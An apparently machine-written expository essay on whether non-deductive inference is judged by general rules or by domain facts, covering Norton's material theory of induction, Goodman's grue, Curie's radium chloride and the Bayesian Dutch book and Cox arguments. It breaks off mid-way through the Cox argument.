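# Whether non-deductive inference can be judged by general rules or only by domain knowledge

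## Non-deductive inference and the puzzle of bismuth and wax

A deductive inference is one whose premises guarantee its conclusion. If every metal conducts electricity and bismuth is a metal, then bismuth must conduct electricity. In a non-deductive inference, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Someone who has eaten bread every day for thirty years has good reason to expect tomorrow's loaf to be nourishing, but it could still be poisonous. Almost everything scientists believe about cases they have not examined rests on non-deductive inference. So does most safety review, as when engineers test an AI system, find no serious fault, and conclude that it will behave acceptably once people use it.

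Philosophers disagree about what makes a non-deductive inference good. Some look for rules that hold in every subject, as the rules of arithmetic do. Others hold that only facts about the subject at hand can make an inference good. The best-known of this second group is John D. Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh.

In its older, narrower sense, "induction" means generalising from some cases to all. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, uses it for any legitimate inference whose conclusion goes beyond what can be deduced from the premises. In that broad sense, "inductive" and "non-deductive" mean the same thing.

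Most everyday examples belong to one of four kinds. Enumerative induction is reasoning from observed cases to all cases, or to the next one, as with the bread. Analogy is reasoning that two things alike in some respects are also alike in another. A gardener whose tomatoes did well against a south wall, for example, plants peppers there because the two plants have similar needs. Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. A person who wakes to find the street, the cars and the roofs all wet concludes that it rained, since a street-cleaning lorry would have left the roofs dry.

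Probabilistic inference assigns a number to how strongly the premises support the conclusion. The chance of at least one head in ten independent tosses of a fair coin is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.999, so it is reasonable to expect a head. The calculation is deductive, but the step from "very probable" to expecting a head on this occasion is not, because ten tails in a row sometimes happen.

With any of these a person may reason impeccably and still end up believing something false. Philosophers call that chance inductive risk.

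### Why philosophers hoped for rules

Deductive logic is respected in large part because anyone can check a deductive argument by its form alone. In Norton's arithmetic example, six cartons of a dozen eggs make seventy-two eggs, and six troupes of a dozen acrobats make seventy-two acrobats. Nobody needs to know anything about eggs or acrobats to get the answer, because both calculations fill in the blanks of the same pattern. Such a pattern is called a schema, and deductive logic has schemas that work whatever goes into the blanks.

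It was natural to want the same for non-deductive inference. The oldest candidate is the schema of enumerative induction:

Some A's are B's.
Therefore, all A's are B's.

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) uses two examples to show the problem with the schema "Some As are B, so all As are B." Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Both inferences fit the schema perfectly.

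Yet the bismuth inference is so secure that chemistry textbooks print the melting points of elements after measurements on a few samples, while the wax inference is hardly worth making. Bismuth is an element, whereas "wax" is a loose name for a family of mixtures, including beeswax, which melts well below 91°C. More samples would not necessarily help, because a chemist could melt a thousand candles from one factory, get the same reading every time, and still know almost nothing about wax in general.

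The puzzle is much older than Norton's version. In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that when a chemist announces the properties of a newly discovered substance, people accept that all of it will behave the same way, even if the chemist examined only one specimen. Any doubt they have is about whether the chemist did the experiment properly. But one reliable witness's report of catching a grey crow in an unexplored country would outweigh all the black crows anyone has ever seen. "Why is a single instance, in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction," Mill asked, when in others countless agreeing instances count for so little? He thought that anyone who could answer "has solved the problem of induction."

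Mill also discussed the belief that all swans are white, which Europeans held for thousands of years and which turned out to be wrong. He thought this mistake should not have made them doubt that all men carry their heads above their shoulders, even though the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported otherwise, because birds vary in colour far more readily than people vary in the position of their main organs. That reason depends on knowledge about animals that the form of the two arguments doesn't contain.

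A defender of the schema can reply that it is shorthand for a rule with an extra condition, perhaps that the A's must form a uniform class. Norton objects that nobody can say what "uniform" means here without mentioning bismuth and wax. Samples of bismuth differ in shape, weight and location, while samples of wax all soften when warmed, so the rule must require uniformity in the property under discussion. But to say that the A's are uniform in that property is only to say that the generalisation will work. This is a strong objection to this repair, but it does not by itself prove that no better one exists. Norton's larger claim, that none can, depends on a survey of many other rules.

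### Grue, and the appeal to natural kinds

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a way to make the same difficulty much worse. Pick a future date, say the first day of 2100. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Every one of them is also grue, by the definition. So the schema supports the conclusion that all emeralds are green, and from the very same stones it supports the conclusion that all emeralds are grue. These conclusions contradict each other about every emerald that people first examine in 2100 or later, since a grue one would have to be blue. (No stone has to change colour for this. The definition sorts stones by when someone first looks at them.)

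Anyone with a little ingenuity can invent a word of this sort for any prediction, so a schema that allows any word supports every prediction and is useless.

Goodman argued that banning words whose definitions mention a date would not solve the problem. His argument uses a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. Swapping the words turns each pair of definitions into the other, so a test based only on form gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

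Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, accepts that grue defeats unrestricted enumerative induction but denies that it threatens every account of induction. Goodman's argument needs the symmetry between the two vocabularies to be perfect. If somebody made it perfect by rewriting all of science in grue-like terms, Norton argues, the two versions might well be two notations for the same facts, much as two sets of map coordinates can describe one landscape, and induction would have nothing to choose between. In ordinary life the symmetry is imperfect because other facts about emeralds and light distinguish green from grue, and an account of induction that can use those facts escapes Goodman's argument. If Norton is right, grue defeats only rules that depend on form alone.

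W. V. O. Quine, another American philosopher, drew on such a difference. Two green emeralds really are alike, Quine argued, but two grue ones need not be, since one may be green and the other blue. Induction works on similar things, or things of one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. Zinc is a standard example, but "culinary vegetables" is not a natural kind. One could therefore require that A and B in the schema both stand for natural kinds, which would rule out both grue and wax.

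But a reasoner still has to find out which kinds are natural. Many people would assume jade is a single mineral, and it takes a mineralogist to know that the name covers two. If a kind counts as natural when it supports induction, which is one of the usual criteria, the amended schema amounts to advice to generalise wherever generalising works.

Norton adds that the requirement is too loose even where it applies. Being a perfect cube is a clearly natural property, and some crystals of common salt are perfect cubes. No chemist would conclude that all of them are, and salt can crystallise as octahedra when urea is present. Membership of the cubic system, a family of shapes with three equal axes at right angles, does carry over from one crystal of salt to the rest, but crystallographers had to work to find that out. The requirement also doesn't determine how strong a permitted inference is.

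This would not have troubled Quine much. He held that people start with an inborn, general sense of similarity, which evolution has made reasonably useful, and that each science in time replaces it with standards of its own. A zoologist, for instance, can ask how recently two animals shared an ancestor instead of how alike they look. This view puts Quine closer to those who rely on domain knowledge than to those who hope for a universal schema.

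### Hume's problem

Even a rule that sorted all these cases correctly would face a problem that the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in 1739. In Henderson's reconstruction of the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, anyone who expects the next loaf to nourish because past loaves did so is assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove this assumption, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Trying to prove it from experience would be circular, because every argument from experience already assumes it. The same difficulty arises for any rule of non-deductive inference. Its defender may point to a long record of success, but concluding that the success will continue requires another non-deductive inference. If that inference relies on the same rule, the justification is circular, and if it relies on a different rule, that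 rule needs justifying too, and so on without end. Hume did not expect anyone to stop making such inferences, and attributed them to custom. One of the main disagreements between Norton and Norton's critics is whether a theory that appeals to facts instead of rules can avoid both the circularity and the regress.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about rules and domain knowledge are often answering different questions. One may be asking what makes an inference good, another how the person making it can know it is good, and a third how someone else should check it. Answering one of these questions largely does not settle the others.

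An inference's warrant, which is what makes it good, depends on how its premises and conclusion are related, regardless of what anyone thinks. Norton compares inferring to adding. A person who adds seven to five traces a relation among numbers that holds whether or not anyone does the sum. Norton likewise holds that facts license an induction "whether the inducing scientist is aware of them or not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, an older entry than Henderson's, calls the task of saying what distinguishes good inductions from bad ones the characterization problem, and expresses doubt that it has a rewarding general answer.

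Making a good inference is easier than knowing that it is good. An alchemist who melted a few samples of pure gold and generalised to all gold made, in Norton's sense, as good an inference as a modern chemist would, but was in no position to know it. Until Lavoisier and others established modern chemistry, from the late eighteenth century, nobody had reliably sorted elements and compounds from mixtures, so it was hard to tell which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample.

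Car owners accept a good mechanic's diagnosis because of the mechanic's record, without following the reasoning. A reviewer of a safety argument is in a different position. The reviewer may know less about the system than the argument's author, have only a few days, and suspect that the author badly wants a particular answer. A list of general questions could then be the best tool available, even if facts about the system make the argument good or bad. Conversely, someone can consistently believe that a universal calculus defines good inference and still leave the checking to a specialist, because they think only a specialist can supply sensible numbers. So if either checklists or expert judgement work better in practice, that is evidence about how to review arguments, and only indirectly about what warrants them.

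The main positions in the dispute do not all address the same one of these questions. In Norton's material theory of induction, which is mainly about warrant, inferences are warranted by facts that hold only within a limited domain. Bayesians hold that the probability calculus governs good reasoning in every subject, with facts about the domain supplying the numbers. Learning theorists prove mathematically which general methods of learning from data succeed, and under what assumptions. Deductivists treat a good non-deductive argument as a deductive one with an unstated premise, so the only doubt is whether that premise is true. Defenders of default argument schemes start from recurring patterns, such as the argument from expert opinion, and hold that each supports its conclusion until someone produces a defeater, a consideration that would remove or weaken the support.

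## Norton's material theory of induction

Norton's answer to the puzzle of bismuth and wax is that samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties, which supports the bismuth inference, while nothing comparable is true of waxes. The material theory of induction extends this answer to every good non-deductive inference, holding that each is good because of a truth about its subject matter, whatever the form of the argument.

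In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton condenses the theory into three slogans: there are no universal rules of inductive inference, facts warrant all inductive inferences, and all inductive inference is local. "Local" means that the warranting facts hold only in limited domains, so a pattern of inference that works in chemistry may have no counterpart in astronomy.

Facts usually serve as premises, but they can also license inferences. In deductive logic, for example, "If the pipes freeze, they will burst" describes some pipes, and it also entitles anyone who finds them frozen to conclude that they will burst. Norton thinks facts license inductive inferences in the same way, except that these facts tend to contain a word like "generally", which leaves room for the conclusion to be false.

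The word "generally" means different things in different contexts. Ten tosses of a fair coin will generally not all be heads, and here "generally" stands for a definite rate of failure, one run in 1,024 on average. Metallic elements are generally solid at room temperature, but there is only one periodic table, so nobody can sample others to see how often the statement fails. Norton therefore rejects the assumption that a number can express the strength of every inference, and this is the root of his disagreement with the Bayesians.

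Because the facts warrant an inductive inference, its warrant doesn't depend on what the reasoner believes. Suppose two physicians hold incompatible views about how a disease spreads, and each reasons carefully to a prediction that contradicts the other's. On Norton's account, at most one of them inferred well, though many people would say that both reasoned well and one was misinformed.

Norton thinks induction can be justified, and he allows the familiar schemas. Enumerative induction, inference to the best explanation and probability calculations each work in some domains, and a scientist may use any of them where the local facts support it.

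### Curie's tiny sample of radium chloride

Norton's main example comes from Marie Curie's doctoral dissertation of 1903. She had processed several tons of uranium ore residue to get a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride. Separating it from barium chloride took several thousand crystallisations because radium and barium are chemically so similar. She reported in a few lines that the crystals were elongated needles that looked exactly like those of barium chloride. Ten years later the physicist Ernest Rutherford repeated this as a fact about radium salts in general, though chemists must have seen very few crystals of these salts.

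Marie Curie's inference from specks of radium chloride to the claim that all radium chloride crystallises like barium chloride looks like enumerative induction from "some" to "all". But the same specks had many other properties. Curie had prepared them, they were in Paris, and they weighed less than half a gram. Nobody would infer from them that all radium chloride is in Paris. The description of the samples matters as much as the choice of property. If Curie had described hers as "substances in my laboratory", she would have concluded by the same schema that every substance there crystallised like barium chloride.

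Repairing the schema by excluding words that refer to places would also exclude the sound inference from "all known kangaroos are native to Australia" to "all kangaroos are native to Australia." Norton expects every such restriction to fail in the same way.

Curie knew which property to pick because mineralogists had spent a century working out what crystals of a single substance have in common. Such crystals differ in shape but usually share a crystallographic system, such as the cubic system of common salt, much as snowflakes differ in shape but share a six-sided symmetry. Mineralogists of Curie's time counted six systems. Radium chloride belongs to the monoclinic system, which has three unequal axes, two of them meeting at a slant and the third at right angles to both.

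Around 1800, the French mineralogist René Just Haüy proposed that every crystalline substance consisted of tiny blocks, all of one shape. If so, the basic form of all samples of a substance could be deduced from one good sample. But Haüy's blocks could not always fill space, and chemists kept finding cases of polymorphism, in which a substance crystallises in more than one system. Carbon, for instance, forms both graphite and diamond. A weaker principle survived: "Generally, each crystalline substance has a single characteristic crystallographic form." According to Norton, this fact warranted Curie's inference.

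The remaining risk was that radium chloride might be one of the exceptions. This risk is also why Norton denies that the theory turns induction into deduction with a hidden premise. Haüy's original principle was strong enough to guarantee Curie's conclusion, but it was false. The true principle allows exceptions, so it supports her conclusion without guaranteeing it.

Curie's wording reduced the risk further. She said that radium chloride's crystals were like barium chloride's, without naming a crystal system. Chemists already knew that substances with similar chemistry tend to form similar crystals. If radium chloride turned out to have a second form, barium chloride would probably have a matching one, and the comparison would still hold.

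Historians and philosophers have found this account too simple. Pat Corvini objected to the unqualified "all samples", and Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, agreed to change it to all samples "prepared under comparable conditions". He admits that this phrase covers many conditions, including the temperature of the solution, the rate of evaporation, the walls of the vessel and any impurities. McCaskey (2020), in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, adds that Curie had worked with the two chlorides side by side for years and that crystallography was her husband's speciality, so she was relying on far more than one principle about crystals.

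These corrections don't weaken the claim that facts about chemistry, and not a schema, made the inference good, since they add more such facts. But they make the warrant harder to write down. A reader who wanted to check Curie's inference could look up the principle about crystals in a textbook, whereas much of what she had learned in the laboratory was not in one.

### Why any inference can fail

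Norton has three arguments for the theory. First, every universal schema that philosophers have proposed has failed somewhere. Second, where a schema does succeed, local facts explain its success. Third, any inference that goes beyond its premises would fail if the facts of the world were unfavorable to it.

The argument from hostile worlds is the one meant to explain why the theory is true. Suppose someone infers from a town's snowy past winters that next winter will be snowy too. In a stable climate this is a good inference, though an unusually mild winter could still make the conclusion false. If the climate is warming rapidly, the inference is bad even if it happens to snow. Since the premise doesn't specify the climate, anyone who draws the conclusion is relying on a further fact.

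Any inference whose conclusion asserts more than its premises assumes something about the world, because there is always some way the world could be that would make inferences of that kind fail repeatedly. Even careful experimenters rely on such assumptions, which can be wrong. In 2011 physicists reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, partly because of a loose cable. A defender of rules might suggest that a rule and the facts together justify an inference. Norton replies that if the rule adds anything to the premises, it too will work only if the world is a certain way, so the rule is itself warranted by a fact.

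The inference "It snowed and it was cold, therefore it snowed" holds in any climate because the meaning of "and" guarantees it.

This argument shows only that every non-deductive inference depends on facts. A single fact, true everywhere, might still support them all, in which case there could be a universal rule. Mill thought the uniformity of nature was such a fact. But nature is not uniform in most respects, and Mill himself saw that the difficulty was in saying which respects count. Norton agrees with the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who concluded in 1953 that every version of the uniformity principle is either too strong to be true or too weak to be useful.

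A universal fact may exist even though nobody has found one. Norton accepts that this part of his case needs other support, some of which comes from the failure of particular schemas. As McCaskey points out, the argument for the theory is therefore itself non-deductive: many formal theories have been tried and all have failed, so the next one probably will too. The strength of that argument depends on how the schemas fail.

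### Simplicity, explanation and analogy

Scientists often say that they chose a hypothesis because it was the simplest. In curve fitting, the standard example, a researcher finds that a straight line and a more complicated curve both pass close to the plotted measurements, and chooses the line. The general procedure is to try polynomials in order of complexity (straight line, quadratic, cubic and so on) and stop once extra terms seem only to fit random errors in the data.

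The trouble is that which curve counts as simple depends on which variables the researcher plots. Suppose the data fit the line y = x. Someone else could describe the same data with the variable z = sin⁻¹(x). The relationship is then y = sin z, which as a polynomial is

y = z − z³/3! + z⁵/5! − z⁷/7! + …

and goes on forever. The first researcher finds the answer at the first attempt. The second, following the same procedure, must stop at some finite polynomial and so can never find it. To choose between x and z, one has to know what the numbers measure.

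One also has to know which curves to try. Newtonian mechanics implies that a comet's path is an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola, and most comets have such elongated paths that the three are hard to tell apart. Nineteenth-century comet hunters therefore started with a parabola rather than a straight line. If it fitted badly, they tried an ellipse next, because a comet on an elliptical path keeps coming back and so is more likely to be seen, and tried a hyperbola last. For tides, the physicist William Thomson combined twenty-three regular oscillations, each with its own physical cause, such as the bulges that the moon and sun raise in the sea. The American agency that predicts coastal tides now uses a standard set of thirty-seven, and difficult harbours can need over a hundred. These are the right curves for tides even though they are very complicated by the usual measure.

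Norton argues that an appeal to simplicity is shorthand for an appeal to background facts. He accepts that preferring simple curves often works, and says it does so when people have already used those facts to choose the variables and the family of curves.

Inference to the best explanation also depends on facts about the domain. In the late 1920s Edwin Hubble found that light from distant galaxies is shifted towards the red, and that the shift grows in proportion to a galaxy's distance. Physicists knew of two processes that could produce such a shift. Light from a galaxy that is moving away arrives with a longer wavelength, and strong gravity can have a similar effect by slowing processes at the source. Filtering by gas between the galaxies would not explain the shift, because a filter only removes some of the colours, and Hubble's spectral lines, the marks that particular elements leave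 at particular wavelengths, had all moved. Chemists knew of no substance that could shift them in this way. Motion away from us was the best explanation, because in a uniform expansion a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast.

Physics and chemistry supplied both the candidate explanations and the reasons for ranking them. As Norton observes, nobody had to decide first whether a good explanation is one that gives causes, applies a general law or unifies different phenomena. People who accept different facts will rank explanations differently. If a controlled trial seemed to show that prayer heals the sick, a theist might accept divine intervention as the best explanation, while an atheist would look for a flaw in the trial.

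Norton later examined eight historical cases and found that explanatory power itself did not support the winning hypothesis in any of them. The winning hypothesis fitted the evidence, while its rivals either contradicted the evidence or needed extra, unsupported assumptions. In Norton's view, the weak point of such arguments is the final step, from "better than its rivals" to "true", because it assumes that no one has overlooked a better hypothesis.

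In *A Material Theory of Abduction*, Aizawa argues that scientists sometimes count a hypothesis's ability to explain the evidence as a reason to believe it. His example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's argument that sodium ions flowing into a nerve fibre produce the initial rise of its electrical impulse. Aizawa presents his account as a material theory too, so one can agree with Norton that local facts, rather than universal rules, warrant inductive inferences and still give explanation more weight than he does.

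Analogy infers a further similarity from known ones, and its schema is perhaps the least promising of the three. Whales live in the sea like fish, but they don't breathe through gills.

Galileo's use of analogy in 1610 turned out much better. Watching the waxing moon through a telescope, he saw bright points appear in the dark part just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and merge with it. Mountains on Earth look like this at sunrise, when the peaks catch the light before the valleys do, and Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains. His argument fits the schema, but so does the bad argument that the moon's mountains have ski resorts because some mountains on Earth do.

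Norton argues that a fact about light separates the two inferences. The patterns on the moon are shadows, which opaque bodies cast because light travels in straight lines. Ski resorts play no part in making shadows. Given this fact, Galileo could have left out the Earth and used geometrical diagrams to show that lunar mountains would produce the patterns he saw. Mentioning sunrise made the diagrams unnecessary, since his readers had all seen one. The inference was still not certain, because he had to argue that other causes of the patterns were unlikely.

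The best-known attempt to improve the schema for analogy, which Mary Hesse developed in the 1960s, weighs the similarities between two things against their differences. It also requires a suitable connection, such as a causal one, between the known similarity and the inferred one. This excludes the ski resorts. But a user must still judge what counts as similar, what counts as a suitable connection and how to weigh similarities against differences, and Norton objects that nobody has given formal rules for these judgments. Paul Bartha, who has developed the approach further, replied that researchers often draw analogies before they can say what fact connects the two cases. Norton grants this but says it concerns how scientists find good analogies, while his theory is about what makes them good.

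Bartha's example shows a drawback of that answer. In 1871 the physicist George Stoney suggested that hydrogen gives off light at only certain frequencies for the same sort of reason that a violin string sounds only certain notes. The real cause is quantum-mechanical, so on Norton's theory the analogy was never warranted. But nobody in 1871 could have known that, and the theory would have given Stoney no way to judge the analogy except by studying hydrogen.

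The three schemas fail in much the same way. In their general form, they permit absurd conclusions. Adding facts about the subject improves each schema but makes it apply to fewer subjects. Norton's theory takes this to the limit by holding that facts about the subject alone justify an inference. The pattern makes it likely that other general schemas will fail too, though a survey of examples cannot rule out one that succeeds.

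### Moving the risk from the schema to a fact

Anyone who draws a non-deductive conclusion takes an inductive risk. To judge how large it is, Norton recommends finding and stating the fact that the inference relies on, then asking how sure one can be of it. This is a question about the world, which people know how to investigate. If the inference rests on a schema instead, they have to ask how reliable that schema is in general, and nobody has a useful answer to, for example, how often the best explanations are true.

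For example, a pollster who asks a thousand voters and draws a conclusion about millions can defend it by saying that he or she chose the voters at random, so that each had an equal chance of selection. This is a better defence than saying that samples tend to resemble populations, because some samples don't. Random selection is a claim about what happened, so a critic can check it by asking how the pollster picked the names and who refused to answer. If the claim is false, the pollster can change the method.

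People had long noticed that the tides follow the moon, and they could guess that the moon caused them, but many things vary together without one causing the other. After Newton, the guess relied instead on the theory of gravitation, which had much other evidence behind it and implied that the moon's pull would raise tides. In the nineteenth century, astronomers used the same theory to calculate the position of an unknown planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and so discovered Neptune. In cases like these, scientists became better at induction by learning more physics, without having to invent a new rule of inference.

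Moving the inductive risk from a schema to a factual claim doesn't reduce it, since an unexamined claim may be just as shaky as the schema it replaced. But the claim gives people something definite to examine, and if they find it doubtful, they can look for more evidence or revise it.

Sometimes the fact is so strong that, together with the evidence, it entails the conclusion. Newton's argument about gravity is the classic example. It was not enough for him to show that a force weakening with the square of the distance would produce the orbits that astronomers saw, because some other force might produce them too. So he worked out what other forces would do. Suppose that the sun's pull on a planet is proportional to 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance between them. For a nearly circular orbit, the angle the planet sweeps out between its nearest and farthest points from the sun is, in modern notation,

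180° / √(3 − n).

If n is exactly 2, the angle is 180°, so a planet's nearest and farthest points lie on opposite sides of the sun and the long axis of its orbit stays where it is. If n were 2.01, the axis would turn by nearly two degrees with each orbit. Astronomers had found that the axes of the planets' orbits hardly move. Given Newton's mechanics and a force of this form, this observation deductively implies that n is 2 or extremely close to it.

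Norton says there is no trickery in this, because the scientist has already taken the risk in accepting the background facts. Newton's deduction, for example, was valid, but the mechanics he used as a premise turned out not to be exactly true. The axis of Mercury's orbit turns very slightly more than his theory allows, even after accounting for the other planets. In 1915 Einstein explained the difference with a new theory of gravity.

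### Hypotheses taken on credit

Scientists starting an investigation may not know any fact that would warrant the inference they want to make. Norton (2025), in a short summary of his second book, says that they can proceed by adopting one as a hypothesis. They must then find independent evidence for the hypothesis or give up the inference that relied on it.

Ancient astronomers had this problem when they tried to work out how far away the planets are, since they could not measure the distances directly. In Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, each planet moves on a small circle whose own centre travels around a larger one. Doubling the size of both circles makes no difference to what an observer on Earth sees, so astronomers could not determine the distances from the planets' observed positions. They therefore assumed that the planets' spheres fit together with no empty space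 between them. This allowed them to calculate the distances, but nobody ever found independent evidence that the spheres were packed in this way, or that they existed.

Copernicus also began with a hypothesis, that the Earth and the other planets go around the sun. It fixes the relative sizes of the orbits without any further assumption. Venus, for example, never appears more than about 46° from the sun. If it travels around the sun in a roughly circular orbit inside the Earth's, its distance from the sun must be about sin 46°, or 0.72, of the Earth's. At first this too was on credit, and a large loan it was, since it required people to believe that the ground under their feet was hurtling through space. Newton's mechanics eventually supplied much of the independent support. (Copernican astronomy was itself part of the evidence for Newton's mechanics, and Norton has to show that this kind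 of mutual support is harmless.)

If the Earth goes around the sun, the calculation of Venus's distance was as warranted in 1543 as in 1700. By 1700, however, astronomers had good reason to think it was warranted. Before that, the honest course was to give the distance along with the hypothesis it relied on.

### An older material tradition

Norton presents the theory as a break with thousands of years of looking for formal rules. McCaskey agrees with most of his criticisms of those rules but thinks Norton has the history wrong. According to McCaskey, material accounts of induction prevailed throughout antiquity and again from the Renaissance to the mid-nineteenth century, with Aristotle, Cicero, Francis Bacon and William Whewell among their defenders. The main exception was the medieval Scholastics, who treated induction as listing every case.

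According to McCaskey, the change began in 1826, when Richard Whately of Oxford proposed treating an induction as a syllogism with the unstated premise that what is true of the observed cases is true of all. Mill adopted the idea, and within fifty years it had become the prevailing view. McCaskey also credits the logician Stanley Jevons with being the first to connect induction with probability, in 1874. This is hard to accept, since Laplace had calculated the probability of another sunrise sixty years earlier. But the earlier date doesn't affect the point that Bacon and Whewell had offered no schemas.

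Older writers understood induction differently. Aristotle described it as going from particulars to a universal, and McCaskey, in *Induction in the Socratic Tradition*, points out that this could mean going from statements about particular things to a general statement, or from the things themselves to a general idea. He thinks the second reading prevailed for most of history. On that view, the hard part of learning that magnets attract iron is forming a good concept of a magnet. Asked whether all gunpowder gets hot when lit, Bacon would have tried to find out what heat is instead of collecting more gunpowder. He would have drawn up tables of hot and cold things and compared them until he could say what makes something hot.

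If McCaskey is right, these predecessors only partly support Norton. They rejected schemas, but they believed in general standards for forming and testing concepts, and Bacon's practical instructions alone ran to a hundred and forty pages. McCaskey complains that Norton offers nothing comparable. Norton quotes Whewell on the importance of finding the right system of classification and agrees that it makes generalisation possible, but then, in McCaskey's words, "drops the subject". Telling scientists that facts warrant their inferences does little to show them how to combine those facts.

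Corvini also puts concepts at the centre of induction, and Norton replies that the two of them are talking about different things. He agrees that Curie could not have generalised without the concepts that crystallographers had worked out over the previous century, but he treats this as a matter of how concepts form. His own subject is the inference from one proposition to another with more content. He chose Curie's inference because most of the work on concepts was over by then and the inference was still risky. He seems to be right on this point, since a chemist who has carefully defined graphite and diamond still has to find out which of them a particular process will produce.

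## The Bayesian case for one universal logic

Bayesians agree that chemistry explains the difference between bismuth and wax, but they think the probability calculus can still be a universal rule, with numbers that come from chemistry. Bayesianism is the most popular formal account of non-deductive inference, and Norton spends roughly half of *The Material Theory of Induction* arguing that it is not universal.

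### Bayes' theorem and the melting points

A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the available information supports it, or for how confident a person is of it. P(H) is the prior probability of a hypothesis H, before some evidence E comes in. P(H | E), read "the probability of H given E", takes E into account. Bayes' theorem, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, connects them:

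P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is how probable the evidence was overall:

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)

Nobody disputes Bayes's theorem, which takes two lines to prove. Bayesians add a rule for learning, called conditionalising, under which a person who learns E and nothing else should replace P(H) with P(H | E).

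Suppose a chemist has melted one sample of a substance and wonders whether the substance is uniform, so that every sample melts at the same temperature. Elements nearly always are, so for bismuth the chemist starts at 0.99. For wax the chemist starts at 0.05. Two more samples arrive. If the substance is uniform, both must match the first. If it isn't, let each have an even chance of matching, independently of the other, so that both match with probability 0.25. Both do match. The probability of uniformity is now

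for bismuth: 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.25) ≈ 0.997

for wax: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ 0.17

One rule gives two verdicts, and they are sensible ones. The schema of enumerative induction could not do this.

But the whole difference between the two verdicts comes from the priors, not the rule. This is easier to see with the probabilities written as odds, because the new odds are then the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. Here that ratio is 1 to 0.25, or 4, for both substances. Bismuth goes from 99 to 1 up to 396 to 1, and wax goes from 1 to 19 up to 4 to 19. Someone who agrees with Norton can say that the prior of 0.99 is just the fact that elements are generally uniform, written as a number.

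The rule did, however, fix how far two matching samples should move a person. Anyone who starts at 0.05 for wax and claims to be 90 per cent sure after two matches has made a mistake that a reader who knows no chemistry can point out. The rule also gives how much evidence would make up for the low prior. Each further match doubles the odds, so the generalization about wax would be about as probable after thirteen matches as the one about bismuth is after two.

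This assumes that the matches are independent. The thousand candles from one factory would match whether or not waxes in general are uniform, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and the odds would hardly change. The chemist has to know something about factories to see this. Domain knowledge therefore informs the likelihoods as well as the priors, and the calculus combines the two, as Bayesians claim.

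The Bayesian approach is most useful when the evidence conflicts. Fossils are easiest to explain if the earth is very old, but given Newton's law of cooling, the earth's present temperature is easiest to explain if the earth is young. Inference to the best explanation gives no way to weigh one against the other, whereas a Bayesian who can specify the probabilities can calculate the answer. Norton, who gives this example, counts this as a real advantage over the other general accounts, though he calls specifying the probabilities a "formidable hurdle".

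Bayesians disagree about where priors come from. Objective Bayesians, such as the physicist Edwin Jaynes, think that a given body of information determines one correct prior. Subjective Bayesians, such as the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, allow any priors that obey the probability calculus, and expect shared evidence to bring people's probabilities closer together. For example, a second chemist who gives wax a prior of 0.5 will be at 0.8 after two matches, compared with the first chemist's 0.17, but after thirteen matches both will be above 0.99.

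### Two arguments that support must be probabilistic

The best-known reason for holding that degrees of belief should obey the probability calculus is the Dutch book argument, which the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and de Finetti devised independently. The argument concerns tickets that pay £1 if a given proposition is true and nothing otherwise. It assumes that for every proposition there is a price at which a person would as happily buy the ticket as sell it, that this price measures the person's degree of belief in it, and that the person will accept any combination of trades at those prices. A Dutch book is a set of trades on which the person loses money whatever happens.

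The calculus has three basic rules: no probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Breaking any of them exposes a person to a Dutch book:

- Someone with a negative price for a ticket will pay another person to take it, though the ticket can never cost its holder anything.
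- Someone who prices a certainty at 90p will sell for 90p a ticket on which they are bound to pay out £1. At any price above £1 they will buy a ticket that pays back less than it cost.
- Suppose someone prices "Ann wins the race" at 30p, "Bob wins" at 40p and "Ann or Bob wins" at 60p. A bookmaker sells them the two separate tickets for 70p and buys the joint ticket from them for 60p. If Ann or Bob wins, they collect £1 and pay out £1. If neither wins, they collect and pay nothing. They lose 10p in every case. If the joint price were above 70p, the bookmaker would reverse the trades.

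People whose prices obey all three rules are safe from such a bookmaker. Adding tickets that refund the price if some condition fails lets us derive the usual formula for conditional probability, and from it Bayes' theorem. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to learning by showing that a person who plans to revise their prices by any rule other than conditionalising is also open to a sure loss.

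The physicist Richard Cox found an argument that doesn't mention money. Write [A | B] for how plausible A is given B. Cox assumed that plausibilities are real numbers, that logically equivalent propositions are equally plausible, and that the plausibility of not-A depends only on that of A. He also made an assumption about "and". To judge how plausible it is that a suspect went to Paris and met a banker there, it is enough to judge how plausible the trip is, and then how plausible the meeting is given the trip. In symbols, for some function F,

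[A & B | C] = F([B | C], [A | B & C])

Cox took F to be smooth and strictly increasing, so that making either part more plausible makes the whole more plausible. Now take three propositions joined by "and". It makes no difference to the meaning which two one joins first, so both ways of calculating the plausibility must agree:

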